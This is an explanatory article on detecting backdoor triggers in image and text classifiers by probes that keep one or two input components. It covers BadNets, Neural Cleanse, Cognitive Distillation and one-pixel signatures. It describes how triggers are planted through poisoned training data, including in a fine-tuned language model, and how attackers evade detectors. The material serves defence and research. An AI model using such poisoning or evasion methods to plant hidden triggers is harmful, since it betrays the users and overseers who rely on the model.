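# Detecting backdoor triggers in image and text classifiers with inputs that keep only a few components

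## What is a backdoor trigger, and what can a defender examine?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a trained classifier output a class chosen by an attacker, the target class, when an input carries a particular pattern, the trigger. The trigger may be a small sticker on a road sign or a short phrase in a film review. On ordinary inputs, a classifier with a backdoor performs about as well as any other. Researchers also call such models trojaned. The subject dates from 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted backdoors in classifiers of handwritten digits and road signs (*BadNets*). Defenders have since tried many ways of finding the trigger, including blanking out all but one or two pieces of an input and checking which class the classifier predicts from those pieces alone.

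A piece of an input is usually called a component. It can be a pixel or patch in an image, or a word or token in a text (a token is the word or word fragment that a language model reads as one unit). A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, made of many components, and returns one score per class. The scores are usually probabilities that add up to 1, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. For example, a road-sign classifier with 43 classes returns 43 scores for every picture.

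*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) states the attacker's aim as two conditions. The classifier f should give a clean input x its correct label y, so f(x) = y, and should assign the same input to the target class c once the operation B has added the trigger, so f(B(x)) = c. The first condition keeps the backdoor hidden, because a buyer normally tests a model on clean data. Gu and colleagues found that the error rate of their backdoored digit classifiers on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, so they would have passed an ordinary accuracy test.

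A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is a change to an input that someone computes to fool an untampered model. According to *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues), an adversarial change fits one image and fails on others, while a trigger works on arbitrary images and someone had to train it into the model. In practice the distinction is less clear, because some adversarial patterns work across many images, and networks also learn accidental shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection, describes both problems, along with plain misclassification, as persistent sources of false alarms. So if a defender finds a small pattern with a large effect, it is probably exploitable, but it may not have been planted.

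### Adding a trigger to an input

For images, the standard formula blends the original with a pattern:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

Here x is the clean image, t is the pattern, and m is a mask that holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, with multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the image is unchanged, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. Values in between give a translucent overlay. For example, with m = 0.8, a dark pixel of brightness 0.2 under a white pattern of brightness 1 becomes 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.84. Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020) used both m = 1 and m = 0.8 in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, since a real attacker might use an opaque sticker or a see-through plastic one. Trigger size can be measured by the sum of the mask values, so an opaque 4 × 4 square has size 16.

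Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, write the text counterpart as x′ = x + v, where v is a word or phrase and the plus sign means insertion. Unlike a patch, which covers part of the image, an inserted phrase leaves the original words intact but lengthens the text and shifts the later words. Dai and Chen's phrase can go anywhere in the review, so a defender has to look for it by its content, not its position.

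### A road sign and a film review

Wang and colleagues built their road-sign example from a German dataset with 43 classes and 35,288 training images of 32 × 32 pixels. The trigger was a white 4 × 4 square in the bottom right corner, covering 16 of the 1,024 pixels. They picked a target class at random, stamped the square onto some training images, and relabeled those images as the target class. Across their tasks, stamped images made up 10% to 20% of the training data. After ordinary training, the network had 96.51% accuracy on clean signs, compared with 96.83% for a network trained only on clean data, and it assigned 97.40% of stamped signs to the target class.

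The network learns the rule during training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the total error over all the examples, clean and poisoned. The poisoned images show many different signs but share the white square and the label, so a network that links the two reduces its error on all of them at once. Gu and colleagues compare the result to a pair of networks, one that classifies signs and one that detects the trigger, with a switch that lets the second override the first. The attacker cannot add a second network, because the user has fixed the architecture, but poisoned training can produce the same behaviour in one network's weights. In their road-sign classifier, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present.

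In the BadNets paper, a backdoored network labelled 90.3% of stop signs as speed limits when the images were stamped with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The trigger also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, the network classified the photo as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

The film-review attack uses the same method. Dai and Chen took 10,000 IMDB film reviews, half positive and half negative, to train an LSTM, a type of network that reads text word by word. They inserted a trigger sentence at random positions in some of the negative reviews and relabelled those reviews as positive. The shortest trigger was "I watched this 3D movie", and the other two extended it to 10 and 15 words. The table shows the share of new negative reviews that the network classified as positive when the trigger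 was added.

| Poisoned reviews | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 (1%) | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 200 (2%) | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 500 (5%) | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Accuracy on clean reviews stayed between 83.5% and 84.4% throughout, compared with 84.5% for the clean model. A longer trigger phrase helps the attacker most when they can poison very little of the training data.

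The same attack works on language models. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Flan-T5-small to classify IMDB reviews as positive or negative. They added the phrase "Tell me seriously." to 0.5% of the negative training reviews and relabelled those reviews as positive. Attack success on the test set was 100%, and clean accuracy fell from 92% to 90.9%. They deliberately chose a phrase with no obvious sentiment, because a word like "magnificent", which would also push a negative review towards "positive", would look out of place there and be easier to catch.

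### Inspecting a model and screening an input

Model inspection means deciding whether a trained classifier has a backdoor, without access to a triggered input. Input screening means deciding whether one incoming input carries a trigger. Methods for the two can look alike, but they start from different information. An inspector has the whole model and plenty of time, but does not know the trigger, its position or the target class, and so has to consider every class a possible target. Input screening is a much narrower problem, because if an attack is under way, the trigger is in the input being examined.

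Inspection and screening also place different burdens on the defender. Inspection is done once per model, though it can take a long time. The method of Wang and colleagues searches for a small trigger separately for each class. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, this took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and a full analysis of their largest models could take up to 17 days. Yu and colleagues examine only the weights of a network's last layer, which takes about a millisecond per model. Screening delays every input, and each false alarm affects a legitimate user. Li and colleagues' main objection to screening is that it means using a model before anyone knows whether it is safe.

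What a defender can try depends on what they hold:

- With the weights, a defender can read the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and can use gradients to search for a trigger.
- With class scores only, a defender can submit inputs and watch the probabilities move. Keeping a few components and blanking the rest requires no more than this.
- With labels only, a defender sees the winning class and nothing else. A component that lifts the target class from 5% to 40% leaves no trace if another class still wins. The US standards institute NIST (2025) makes the same distinction for attackers who query a model, and treats label-only access as the more restrictive setting.
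- A few clean examples provide realistic inputs onto which the defender can stamp candidate triggers. Harikumar and colleagues point out that for their search these need no labels.
- With the training set, a defender can hunt for the poisoned examples themselves. NIST notes that this works better when the attacker has poisoned a large fraction of the data than when the poisoning is stealthy.

Many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. According to Reese and colleagues, this is why TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models. Researchers usually assume that the buyer has the model's weights and a small set of clean examples. Someone who rents a model over the internet may see only its scores or labels.

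### Measuring attacks and detectors

Two numbers describe how well an attack works. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that it labels correctly. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic study of image triggers, pairs the success rate with the drop in clean accuracy relative to a clean model, because a large drop would reveal the attack.

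The words "from other classes" matter because a useless trigger would score around 50% if half the test reviews were already positive. Even with only negative reviews, the baseline is above zero, because a classifier with 84.5% accuracy misclassifies some negative reviews as positive even without the trigger. The 57.5% in the table above therefore overstates the trigger's effect.

Two rates measure how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models (or triggered inputs) that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean ones that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, the suspicion score above which the detector flags a model or input. Suppose a detector gives four backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five clean models scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the backdoored models, a detection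 rate of 75%, and one of the clean models, a false alarm rate of 20%. If the defender raises the threshold to 0.75, the false alarm rate falls to zero, but the detection rate falls to 50%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the backdoored model scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.90. In the other two pairs, backdoored models with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 fall below a clean model with a score of 0.7. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. TrojAI switched from cross-entropy to AUROC after cross-entropy turned out to penalize detectors that ranked models well but gave badly calibrated probabilities.

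AUROC does not account for how rare backdoors are. Yu and colleagues report a detection rate of 97.17% and a false alarm rate of 0.95% on a benchmark with more than 5,000 backdoored models. If 10 models in a repository of 10,000 had backdoors, a detector with those rates would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 95 clean models, so roughly nine in ten flags would be wrong.

### Kinds of trigger

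Triggers vary in size. The smallest in Gu and colleagues is a single bright pixel. Harikumar and colleagues used squares from 2 × 2 to 8 × 8 pixels on 32 × 32 images, or 0.4% to 6% of the picture, and Abad and colleagues' survey of earlier attacks includes a patch that fills a quarter of it. In Abad and colleagues' own experiments, with more than 11,000 backdoored models, trigger size affected attack success more than the poisoning rate did. TrojAI also included triggers with no edges, such as a colour filter that gives the whole image a sepia tone. Text triggers range from one word to a full sentence. A common phrase is less noticeable than an odd word but more likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

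A trigger can also be fixed or vary with the input. The white square in the corner is fixed in both appearance and position. Harikumar and colleagues kept the appearance fixed but trained their networks to respond to the patch anywhere in the image, so that an attacker need not place the sticker precisely. Other attacks vary the pattern itself. One that Abad and colleagues tested uses a second network to hide a string chosen by the attacker in each image, as a faint disturbance that differs from image to image. A defender then has no single t in the stamping formula to recover, and such triggers can escape detectors that look for one small pattern.

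The last difference between triggers is which classes they affect. An all-to-one trigger sends inputs of every class to one target. An all-to-all trigger sends each class to a different target. Gu and colleagues trained a network to classify a marked 3 as a 4, a marked 4 as a 5, and so on, and it did so for more than 99% of marked digits. A class-conditional trigger works on only one source class. To train networks with such a trigger, the TrojAI team also put it on images of other classes and left their labels correct, so that the network learned to ignore it there. Class-conditional triggers are harder for a defender to detect. With ten classes and one source class, even the exact trigger flips inputs from only one of the nine non-target classes, so a test that averages over all nine will show a weak effect.

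## How does a probe that keeps one or two components expose a trigger?

A few-component probe keeps one or two components of an input and replaces the rest with a neutral fill value, such as black pixels or a mask token. If the classifier still returns the target class with high confidence, those components were enough to produce it. Suppose a defender blanks all of a road sign except the corner stamped with the white square. A backdoored classifier should still return the attacker's class. If the defender instead keeps only a bit of the sign's red rim, the input contains little evidence for any class, so the classifier should return roughly what it returns for a blank image.

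Let v(S) be the target-class score when a probe keeps the components in the set S and replaces all the others with the fill value. Then v(all) is the score of the whole input, and v(none) is the score of an input made only of fill. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same quantity to study adversarial examples, and fills each masked component with its average over many inputs. The paper uses the logarithm of the class probability as the score, but the examples here use plain probabilities because they are easier to read.

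A defender inspecting a model doesn't know the target class, but this doesn't increase the number of probes needed. One run of the classifier returns a score for every class, so each probe gives v(S) for every possible target.

### Why a trigger should stand out

The method assumes that an ordinary class needs evidence from many components. A single red pixel, for example, could belong to a stop sign, a speed limit sign or a passing car. Ren and colleagues omit the effect of single components, v(i) − v(none), from their analysis of adversarial attacks because one pixel usually contributes very little.

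A trigger is different because poisoned training ties it to the target class on any background. A blank image is another background, though an unusual one that the training data did not include.

This assumption has two weak points. First, some ordinary components are also enough by themselves, especially in text, where "magnificent" is strong evidence that a film review is positive. When Li and colleagues ranked single tokens by the probability of "positive", the trigger word "seriously" ranked only 521st, despite scoring at least 0.98. Second, it may be impossible for any test to distinguish a trigger from a strong natural feature. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that triggers are fundamentally indistinguishable from features already in the dataset, so finding poisoned examples amounts to finding strong features. On that view, a probe can show that a pair of components is enough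 to produce a class, but not that someone planted the pair.

A probe that keeps one or two components can also expose longer triggers, because part of a trigger often sets off the backdoor. *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (2024) found that two words from a longer trigger phrase can be enough to produce the target prediction. *TokenScanner* (2026) found that most fragments of a trigger set off the backdoor in text-to-image models with small add-on weights, and so did most of the tokens with similar internal representations that its scan had ranked highly. A defender therefore may not need to find the exact trigger, although parts of a given attacker's trigger are not guaranteed to work.

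### Keeping a component and deleting it

A keeping test checks whether some components are sufficient for a prediction, while a deleting test removes components from the full input to check whether they were necessary. Both appear in the literature on explaining classifiers and are easy to confuse.

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) gives a standard definition of sufficiency. A set of components S is sufficient if the predicted class stays the same with probability at least δ when S is fixed and all other components are drawn at random. If S is a trigger and the other components come from clean inputs of other classes, fixing S amounts to stamping it onto those inputs, and the probability is the attack success rate of S.

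Larger sets are more likely to be sufficient, and the whole input always is, so finding that S is sufficient is informative only when S is small. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) uses a definition of sufficient cause that also requires minimality, meaning that no smaller part of S is sufficient. A defender can meet this requirement with almost no extra work by testing single components before pairs.

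The table gives invented scores for an input with a trigger. The target-class score is 0.97 for the whole input and 0.10 for a blank one.

| Situation | Keep i alone | Keep i and j | Delete i alone | Tests that reveal i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component i is the whole trigger | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.02 | Keeping and deleting |
| The trigger needs both i and j | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.02 | Deleting, or keeping the pair |
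| Components i and j each hold a full copy of the trigger | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | Keeping |
| Component i is the trigger, but the input belongs to the target class anyway | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | Keeping |

Researchers have built triggers like the one in the second row. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) includes one that consists of two shapes. The network outputs the attacker's class only when both shapes are in the image and behaves normally when only one is present. If each shape fits inside a different component, every single-component probe will miss the trigger, but the probe that keeps both of those components will find it.

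Deleting components one at a time takes only one probe per component and leaves the input looking mostly natural, whereas keeping only one or two produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies deletion to models that write text by filling in masked positions. Its detector masks each token of the prompt in turn and compares the results with those for a fully masked prompt. Because an influential token may be harmless, the detector also gives each token an independence score and flags only tokens that rank high on both influence and independence.

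The main drawback of deleting components is that the defender needs an input that already contains the trigger. Keeping doesn't require such an input, because the defender can make up components and place them on a blank background. It therefore suits model inspection as well as input screening.

### The pair effect

The pair effect is the part of the score that appears only when two components are kept together:

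pair effect = v(i,j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(none)

In an invented example, a blank image gets a target-class score of 0.10. Keeping pixel i raises it to 0.12, and keeping pixel j raises it to 0.11. If the two pixels worked separately, keeping both should give about 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.13. The actual score is 0.97, so the pair effect is 0.97 − 0.12 − 0.11 + 0.10 = 0.84. The formula adds back the blank score, v(none), because v(i) and v(j) both include it, so subtracting them removes it one time too many.

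With log-probabilities, which Ren and colleagues use, the same numbers give a pair effect of about 1.99, so the pair scores about 7.3 times what multiplying the two separate effects would predict. Probabilities can't go above 1, so they compress differences near the top of the scale. Logarithms exaggerate differences near zero, where a change from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 1. A defender who uses logarithms should check that a large pair effect comes with a high score.

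A defender also has to check the single scores, because the pair effect can miss a trigger that consists of one pixel. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of two pixels works as a trigger on its own, with v(i) = v(j) = 0.95 and v(i,j) = 0.97. The pair effect is then 0.97 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.10 = −0.83. A search for large positive pair effects would skip this pair, even though either pixel hijacks the classifier.

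Ren and colleagues measure how two components interact while a set of other components, the context, is also visible, and average over contexts of each size. The pair effect is the special case where the context is empty. They proved that the score of a whole input equals v(none) plus the single-component effects and a weighted sum of pair interactions over contexts of every size. Probes on a blank background therefore measure only a small part of what drives an ordinary prediction, but a small trigger should show up in that part.

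In their experiments, adversarial perturbations mainly changed interactions that depend on many surrounding pixels and had little effect on those that depend on only a few. A pair with a large effect on a blank background would therefore be less likely to be a false alarm caused by an ordinary adversarial weakness. However, these attacks could change every pixel slightly. An adversarial patch concentrates its effect in a few components, so it might well produce a large pair effect too.

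*Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) uses a similar shortcut to explain an image classifier's predictions. Its method searches for groups of pixels that together have a large effect on the classifier's confidence. It replaces the usual average over all possible contexts with two extremes, called self-context and full-context. This reduces the number of runs from exponential to quadratic in the number of components, as in a search over pairs.

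### Choosing the fill value

The fill value can hide a trigger completely. If a component matches the fill, keeping it changes nothing, so v(i) equals v(none). For example, a probe with a black fill cannot detect a black sticker. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, with a method that searches for the smallest part of an image that preserves the network's output. When they replaced removed pixels with zeros, the method kept only the white pixels of a black-and-white trigger. It also dropped dark parts of a horse and a peacock in clean images. They fixed this by filling with a new random colour at every step of the search.

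A classifier also assigns a class to an image that contains only the fill. If an all-grey image scores 0.6 for "speed limit", nearly every grey-filled probe will tend to score high for "speed limit" too. The v(none) term in the pair effect corrects for some of this, but when the starting score is high, a trigger for that class has little room to raise it.

In text, the replacement word may itself influence the model. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) therefore uses several words that carry little meaning, keeping only those that barely change the detector's score when tried in clean prompts. It replaces each token of a suspicious prompt with each of these words in turn and takes the median result, so that one bad substitute doesn't determine the outcome. This is a deletion test on an image generator, but a classifier probe that fills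 gaps with "the" or a mask token has the same problem, since the fill can affect the model's output.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) distinguishes baseline sufficiency, where the prediction stays the same when the remaining components are set to a single fixed baseline, from robust sufficiency, where it stays the same under any change to them, possibly within some limit. A probe with one fill value tests only baseline sufficiency, but an attacker needs something closer to robust sufficiency. Repeating a promising probe with a few different fills brings the test closer to what the attacker needs and takes little extra compute.

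### The procedure

1. **Choose the components and the fill.** Large patches mean fewer probes, but a sticker that lies across a border ends up split between patches. Run the classifier on the blank input and record v(none) for every class.
2. **Score the single components.** Keep each component alone and record all the class scores. Any component that produces a class with high confidence is already a candidate.
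3. **Score the pairs.** Keep every pair and calculate its pair effect for each class.
4. **Look for a class that wins abnormally often.** Compare the classes by how many probes each one wins, and by their highest scores and pair effects.
5. **Confirm the candidate on clean inputs.** Insert the suspicious component or pair into clean inputs from other classes and measure how many switch to the suspected target.

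What counts as abnormal in step 4 depends on the trigger's size relative to the components. If the whole trigger fits inside one of 196 patches, that patch appears in 195 pairs, and the classifier should assign nearly all of them to the same class. A trigger made of two separate pixels in a 1,024-pixel image appears in full in only one of 523,776 pairs. One pair barely changes a count of wins, so the defender also needs the highest scores.

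Looking at the highest scores makes flukes more of a problem. If one harmless pair in 100,000 scores high by chance, a scan of every pixel pair will turn up about five. A defender can set the threshold by running the same scan on models known to be clean. In any model, the class predicted for the blank input will also be predicted for many probes. To test whether that class is the target, the defender has to switch to a fill that favours another class.

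Step 5 removes most accidental pairs, because they rarely work on real backgrounds. The defender should count the switches separately for each original class, in case the trigger is class-conditional.

### Counting the probes

With n components there are n single probes and n(n − 1)/2 pair probes, so doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of probes. A 224 × 224 image cut into 16 × 16 patches has 196 components and 19,110 pairs. A 32 × 32 image with each pixel as a component has 1,024 components and 523,776 pairs. These counts assume the defender has an input that may contain the trigger, so the content of each component is already known.

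A defender who has only the model must also search for the content. If each component can take k values, each pair has k² versions. Two grey pixels with 256 possible values each have 65,536 combinations, so testing all 523,776 pairs takes about 34 billion probes. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, a machine that runs 10,000 probes per second.

| What the defender has | Components | Single probes | Pair probes | Time for the pairs |
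|---|---|---|---|---|
| A suspicious image | 196 patches | 196 | 19,110 | 2 seconds |
| A suspicious image | 1,024 pixels | 1,024 | 523,776 | 52 seconds |
| A suspicious review | 200 words | 200 | 19,900 | 2 seconds |
| Only the model | 1,024 pixels, black or white | 2,048 | 2.1 million | 3.5 minutes |
| Only the model | 1,024 pixels, 256 greys | 262,144 | 34.3 billion | 40 days |
| Only the model | Two tokens in order, vocabulary of 30,000 | 30,000 | 900 million | 25 hours |

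Colour makes the search much larger. A pixel with three colour channels has about 16.8 million possible values, so searching single pixels takes about 17 billion probes, and searching pairs is infeasible. The defender has to either try only a few extreme colours or take components from real inputs and hope that the trigger resembles one of them.

These counts don't depend on the number of classes. This is an advantage over the trigger search of Wang and colleagues, which runs once per class. Using several fills multiplies the total by the number of fills.

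### Cognitive Distillation

Nobody appears to have published a test that compares one- and two-component probes with detectors that read activations and detectors that disturb inputs, on both image and text classifiers. The closest evidence comes from images and concerns the assumption behind the probes, that a trigger is sufficient by itself to produce the network's output. Huang and colleagues' method, Cognitive Distillation, searches for a mask that keeps as little of a single image as possible without changing the network's output. If the assumption is right, backdoored images should need smaller masks than clean ones.

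The method minimises this quantity:

|f(x) − f(x′)| + α · size(m) + β · roughness(m), where x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · δ

The mask m works as in the stamping formula, except that it marks what to keep, and δ is the random colour that fills the removed parts. The term |f(x) − f(x′)| measures how much the network's output for the masked image x′ differs from its output for the original x. The output can be the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities, or the activations of a late layer. The size of the mask is again the sum of its values, and the roughness penalty favours smooth masks over speckled ones. α and β set the weights of the penalties. After adjusting the mask for 100 steps, the detector flags the image if the mask is smaller than a threshold. A defender who has some clean images can set the threshold a chosen number of standard deviations below the average mask size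 for those images.

Huang and colleagues first compared masks across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. The mask for a clean image was large and covered the main object. For the three attacks that use patches or scattered pixels, the mask was small and picked out the trigger. The other eight attacks spread the trigger over the whole image, for example as a faint overlay or a colour filter, but the masks for these images were also small and mostly missed the object.

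They then tested whether the parts inside the masks were enough to plant a backdoor. In the poisoned training images, they restored the clean pixels wherever the mask had marked the trigger as unnecessary, so triggers that had covered the whole image now covered about 40% of it. Networks trained on these images responded to the original triggers about as often as before, and slightly more often for three of the attacks.

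This supports the assumption in a relative sense, since backdoored images needed less evidence than clean ones, but it gives much weaker support to probes of one or two components. In a 32 × 32 image, 40% is about 410 pixels. The true minimum may be a lot smaller, because any pixel with a mask value above 0.05 counted as part of the trigger. But nothing in the experiment suggests that two pixels of a colour filter would be enough.

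The method detected poisoned images well. Huang and colleagues tested it on 12 attacks and six network architectures, poisoning 5% of the data. The table gives the average AUROC as a percentage.

| Detector | What it examines | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Distillation, class scores | Mask size | 96.45 | 94.90 |
| Cognitive Distillation, late-layer activations | Mask size | 92.66 | 91.74 |
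| Frequency analysis | Frequency content of the image | 84.62 | 82.51 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Loss early in training | 83.61 | not applicable |
| Activation clustering | Activations | 82.60 | 73.21 |
| STRIP | Predictions after blending with other images | 78.61 | 75.96 |
| Spectral signatures | Activations | 63.83 | 49.58 |

The averages mostly reflect results on CIFAR-10, which accounts for 11 of the 14 combinations of attack and dataset. The German road signs account for one, the BadNets patch, and a 200-class subset of ImageNet accounts for two. Results also varied a lot between architectures. On training images with the BadNets patch, the class-score version reached 100% with ResNet-18 but only 74.10% with PreActivationResNet-101, a deeper relative, even though the attack succeeded every time on both.

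Huang and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector. Larger or more visible triggers weakened it, but a patch had to be about as big as the main object to escape detection. They then considered an attacker who controls training and trains the network to spread its sensitivity evenly over the poisoned images. The detector's AUROC stayed above 80% for patch triggers. For triggers that restyle the image, the masks grew, but the attacks then worked at most 40% of the time.

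Small masks also turned up in unpoisoned data. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos labelled with 40 attributes, and looked at the 0.5% of images with the smallest masks. For the gender classifier, these images were unusually likely to show blond hair and heavy makeup, a known bias of the dataset. A probe that keeps only a few components would encounter the same shortcuts.

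### Later tests of Cognitive Distillation

Later results were much less consistent. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) used Cognitive Distillation to find poisoned images and then trained the network to unlearn them. With one attack at a time, the average attack success rate fell from 79.20% to 50.54% on CIFAR-10, but only from 74.41% to 69.74% on the German road signs. On CIFAR-10, success dropped from 99.88% to 1.96% for a fixed pattern blended into the image, but only from 92.93% to 91.01% for a small patch, which should be the kind of trigger that suits the method best. These figures depend on the unlearning step as well as the detector, so they don't show that the masks failed to pick out the patch. When several attacks poisoned the same dataset, every existing defence in the comparison left some of the attacks working or ruined the network's accuracy.

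*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested Cognitive Distillation on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, the method still detected a patch trigger with an AUROC of 97.17%. The AUROC fell to 48.68%, about the same as guessing, when the attacker put the patch only on images whose captions already mentioned the target. The paper suggests that the more varied captions in this attack may interfere with the search for a mask. The method took 11.2 hours, compared with 15 minutes for detectors that look for images whose activations lie unusually far from their neighbours.

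The strongest evidence against the assumption that poisoned images have smaller masks came from changing the encoder. The same kind of patch attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, but Cognitive Distillation had an AUROC of only 8.40%, far below chance. The poisoned image had the larger mask in more than nine out of ten pairs of one poisoned and one clean image, so a defender who trusted mask size would have kept most of the poisoned images and thrown out clean ones. The poisoned images still stood out in the activations, where the simplest neighbour-distance detector scored 98.48% on the same model.

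## How are such probes used on image classifiers?

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Signature*, inspect an image classifier by changing one pixel of a blank image at a time and recording how the class scores respond. This is a single-component probe that also searches for the content of the component, so the defender needs no suspicious image. It works as follows:

1. Start from a default image, normally all black.
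2. Pick a pixel and set it to each of 256 brightness values in turn, leaving the other pixels alone.
3. For each class, record the highest score that any of those values produced.
4. Return the pixel to its default value and move on to the next one.

The entry for class k at pixel (i, j) is therefore

S_k(i, j) = max over v of p(class k | default image with pixel (i, j) set to v)

The result is one map per class, each the size of the image. A road-sign classifier with 43 classes and 32 × 32 inputs gets 43 maps of 1,024 numbers each. In an invented example, a black image scores 0.10 for "speed limit". Changing one pixel to mid-grey raises the score to 0.12, and changing it to white raises the score to 0.31. The "speed limit" map then holds 0.31 at that pixel.

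The paper's abstract describes each map entry as the largest change in the prediction, but the formula records the highest score without subtracting the blank image's score. The whole map is therefore high for any class that the blank image already favours, so the relevant evidence is whether a few pixels stand out from their surroundings.

For a 32 × 32 image, the maps take 32 × 32 × 256 = 262,144 runs of the classifier, or about 26 seconds at 10,000 runs per second. A 224 × 224 image takes 12.8 million runs, or about 21 minutes. For colour images, Huang, Peng and colleagues change all three colour channels together. This keeps the number of runs the same, but it seems to limit the search to shades of grey, so the search would never include the exact colour of a bright yellow trigger.

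### Why the signature needs a collection of known models

The maps of clean and backdoored networks differ, but no single cut-off for the peak value would suit both road-sign and handwritten-digit classifiers. When Huang, Peng and colleagues averaged the maps of many road-sign networks, the peak was 0.08 for backdoored networks and 0.03 for clean ones. For handwritten digits, it was 0.33 and 0.27, so the clean digit networks had a much higher peak than the backdoored road-sign networks.

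These figures also suggest that one pixel of a patch trigger rarely determines the classifier's output by itself. Averaging flattens the peaks because the triggers were in different places, so individual maps may be sharper. Even so, a defender who looked only for single pixels that determine the output with high confidence would probably miss many of these backdoors.

Huang, Peng and colleagues instead trained a second classifier, a small convolutional network, to recognise the maps of backdoored models. For most tasks, they trained 300 clean networks and 300 backdoored ones to supply its training examples, with random patches as triggers. They then tested the classifier on 600 new networks, half of them backdoored with small pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The triggers varied in pattern and position, even within a single network. For ImageNet, they used 100 networks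 of each kind instead of 300.

The table shows the share of test networks that each method classified correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Networks | One-pixel signature | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-5 | 95.72% | 60.53% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | LeNet-5 | 94.59% | 63.16% |
| German road signs | 8-layer network | 88.47% | 60.71% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | ResNet-50 | 88.69% | 54.42% |

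The comparison favours the signature because Neural Cleanse, the trigger search by Wang and colleagues, does not learn from example networks and assumes that the trigger stays in one place. The signature also had a success rate above 95% for all-to-all backdoors on 100 test networks, while the rate for Neural Cleanse was near 50%.

The number of reference networks a defender needs depends on the task. For digits, 25 clean and 25 backdoored networks were enough for about 95% accuracy, but road signs took 175 of each to reach 87.31%. Treating each class's map as a separate training example raised accuracy to 97% on road signs and 90% on ImageNet with 100 pairs of networks.

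The reference networks should also resemble the suspect one. When Huang, Peng and colleagues trained the second classifier on digit classifiers of two architectures and tested it on those of a third, accuracy fell to between 76.5% and 85.2%, depending on which architecture they left out.

Running the probes takes seconds to minutes, depending on image size, but the preparation takes a lot of computation and requires training data, which a buyer often lacks. A defender who can train clean networks for the task could also simply use one of those. The method makes more sense for someone who checks many models for the same task, such as the operator of a model repository.

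### Triggers of a single pixel

The signature should work best on triggers that are a single pixel, and such triggers are easy to plant. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a platform for comparing backdoor attacks and tested seven of them with a single opaque pixel as the trigger. They allowed each attack to lower the network's clean accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. The table gives attack success rates, mainly on images of 32 × 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10.

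| Attack | How it works | Success with one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Uses a fixed trigger | 95.1% |
| TrojanNN | Designs a trigger that excites rarely used neurons | 98.1% |
| Reflection Backdoor | Makes the trigger look like a reflection | 77.7% |
| Targeted Backdoor | Moves the trigger around during training | 98.0% |
| Latent Backdoor | Ties the trigger to internal features, to survive later fine-tuning | 100.0% |
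| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | Makes the activations of triggered and clean images look alike | 90.0% |
| Input-Model Co-optimization | Adjusts the trigger and the network together | 99.7% |

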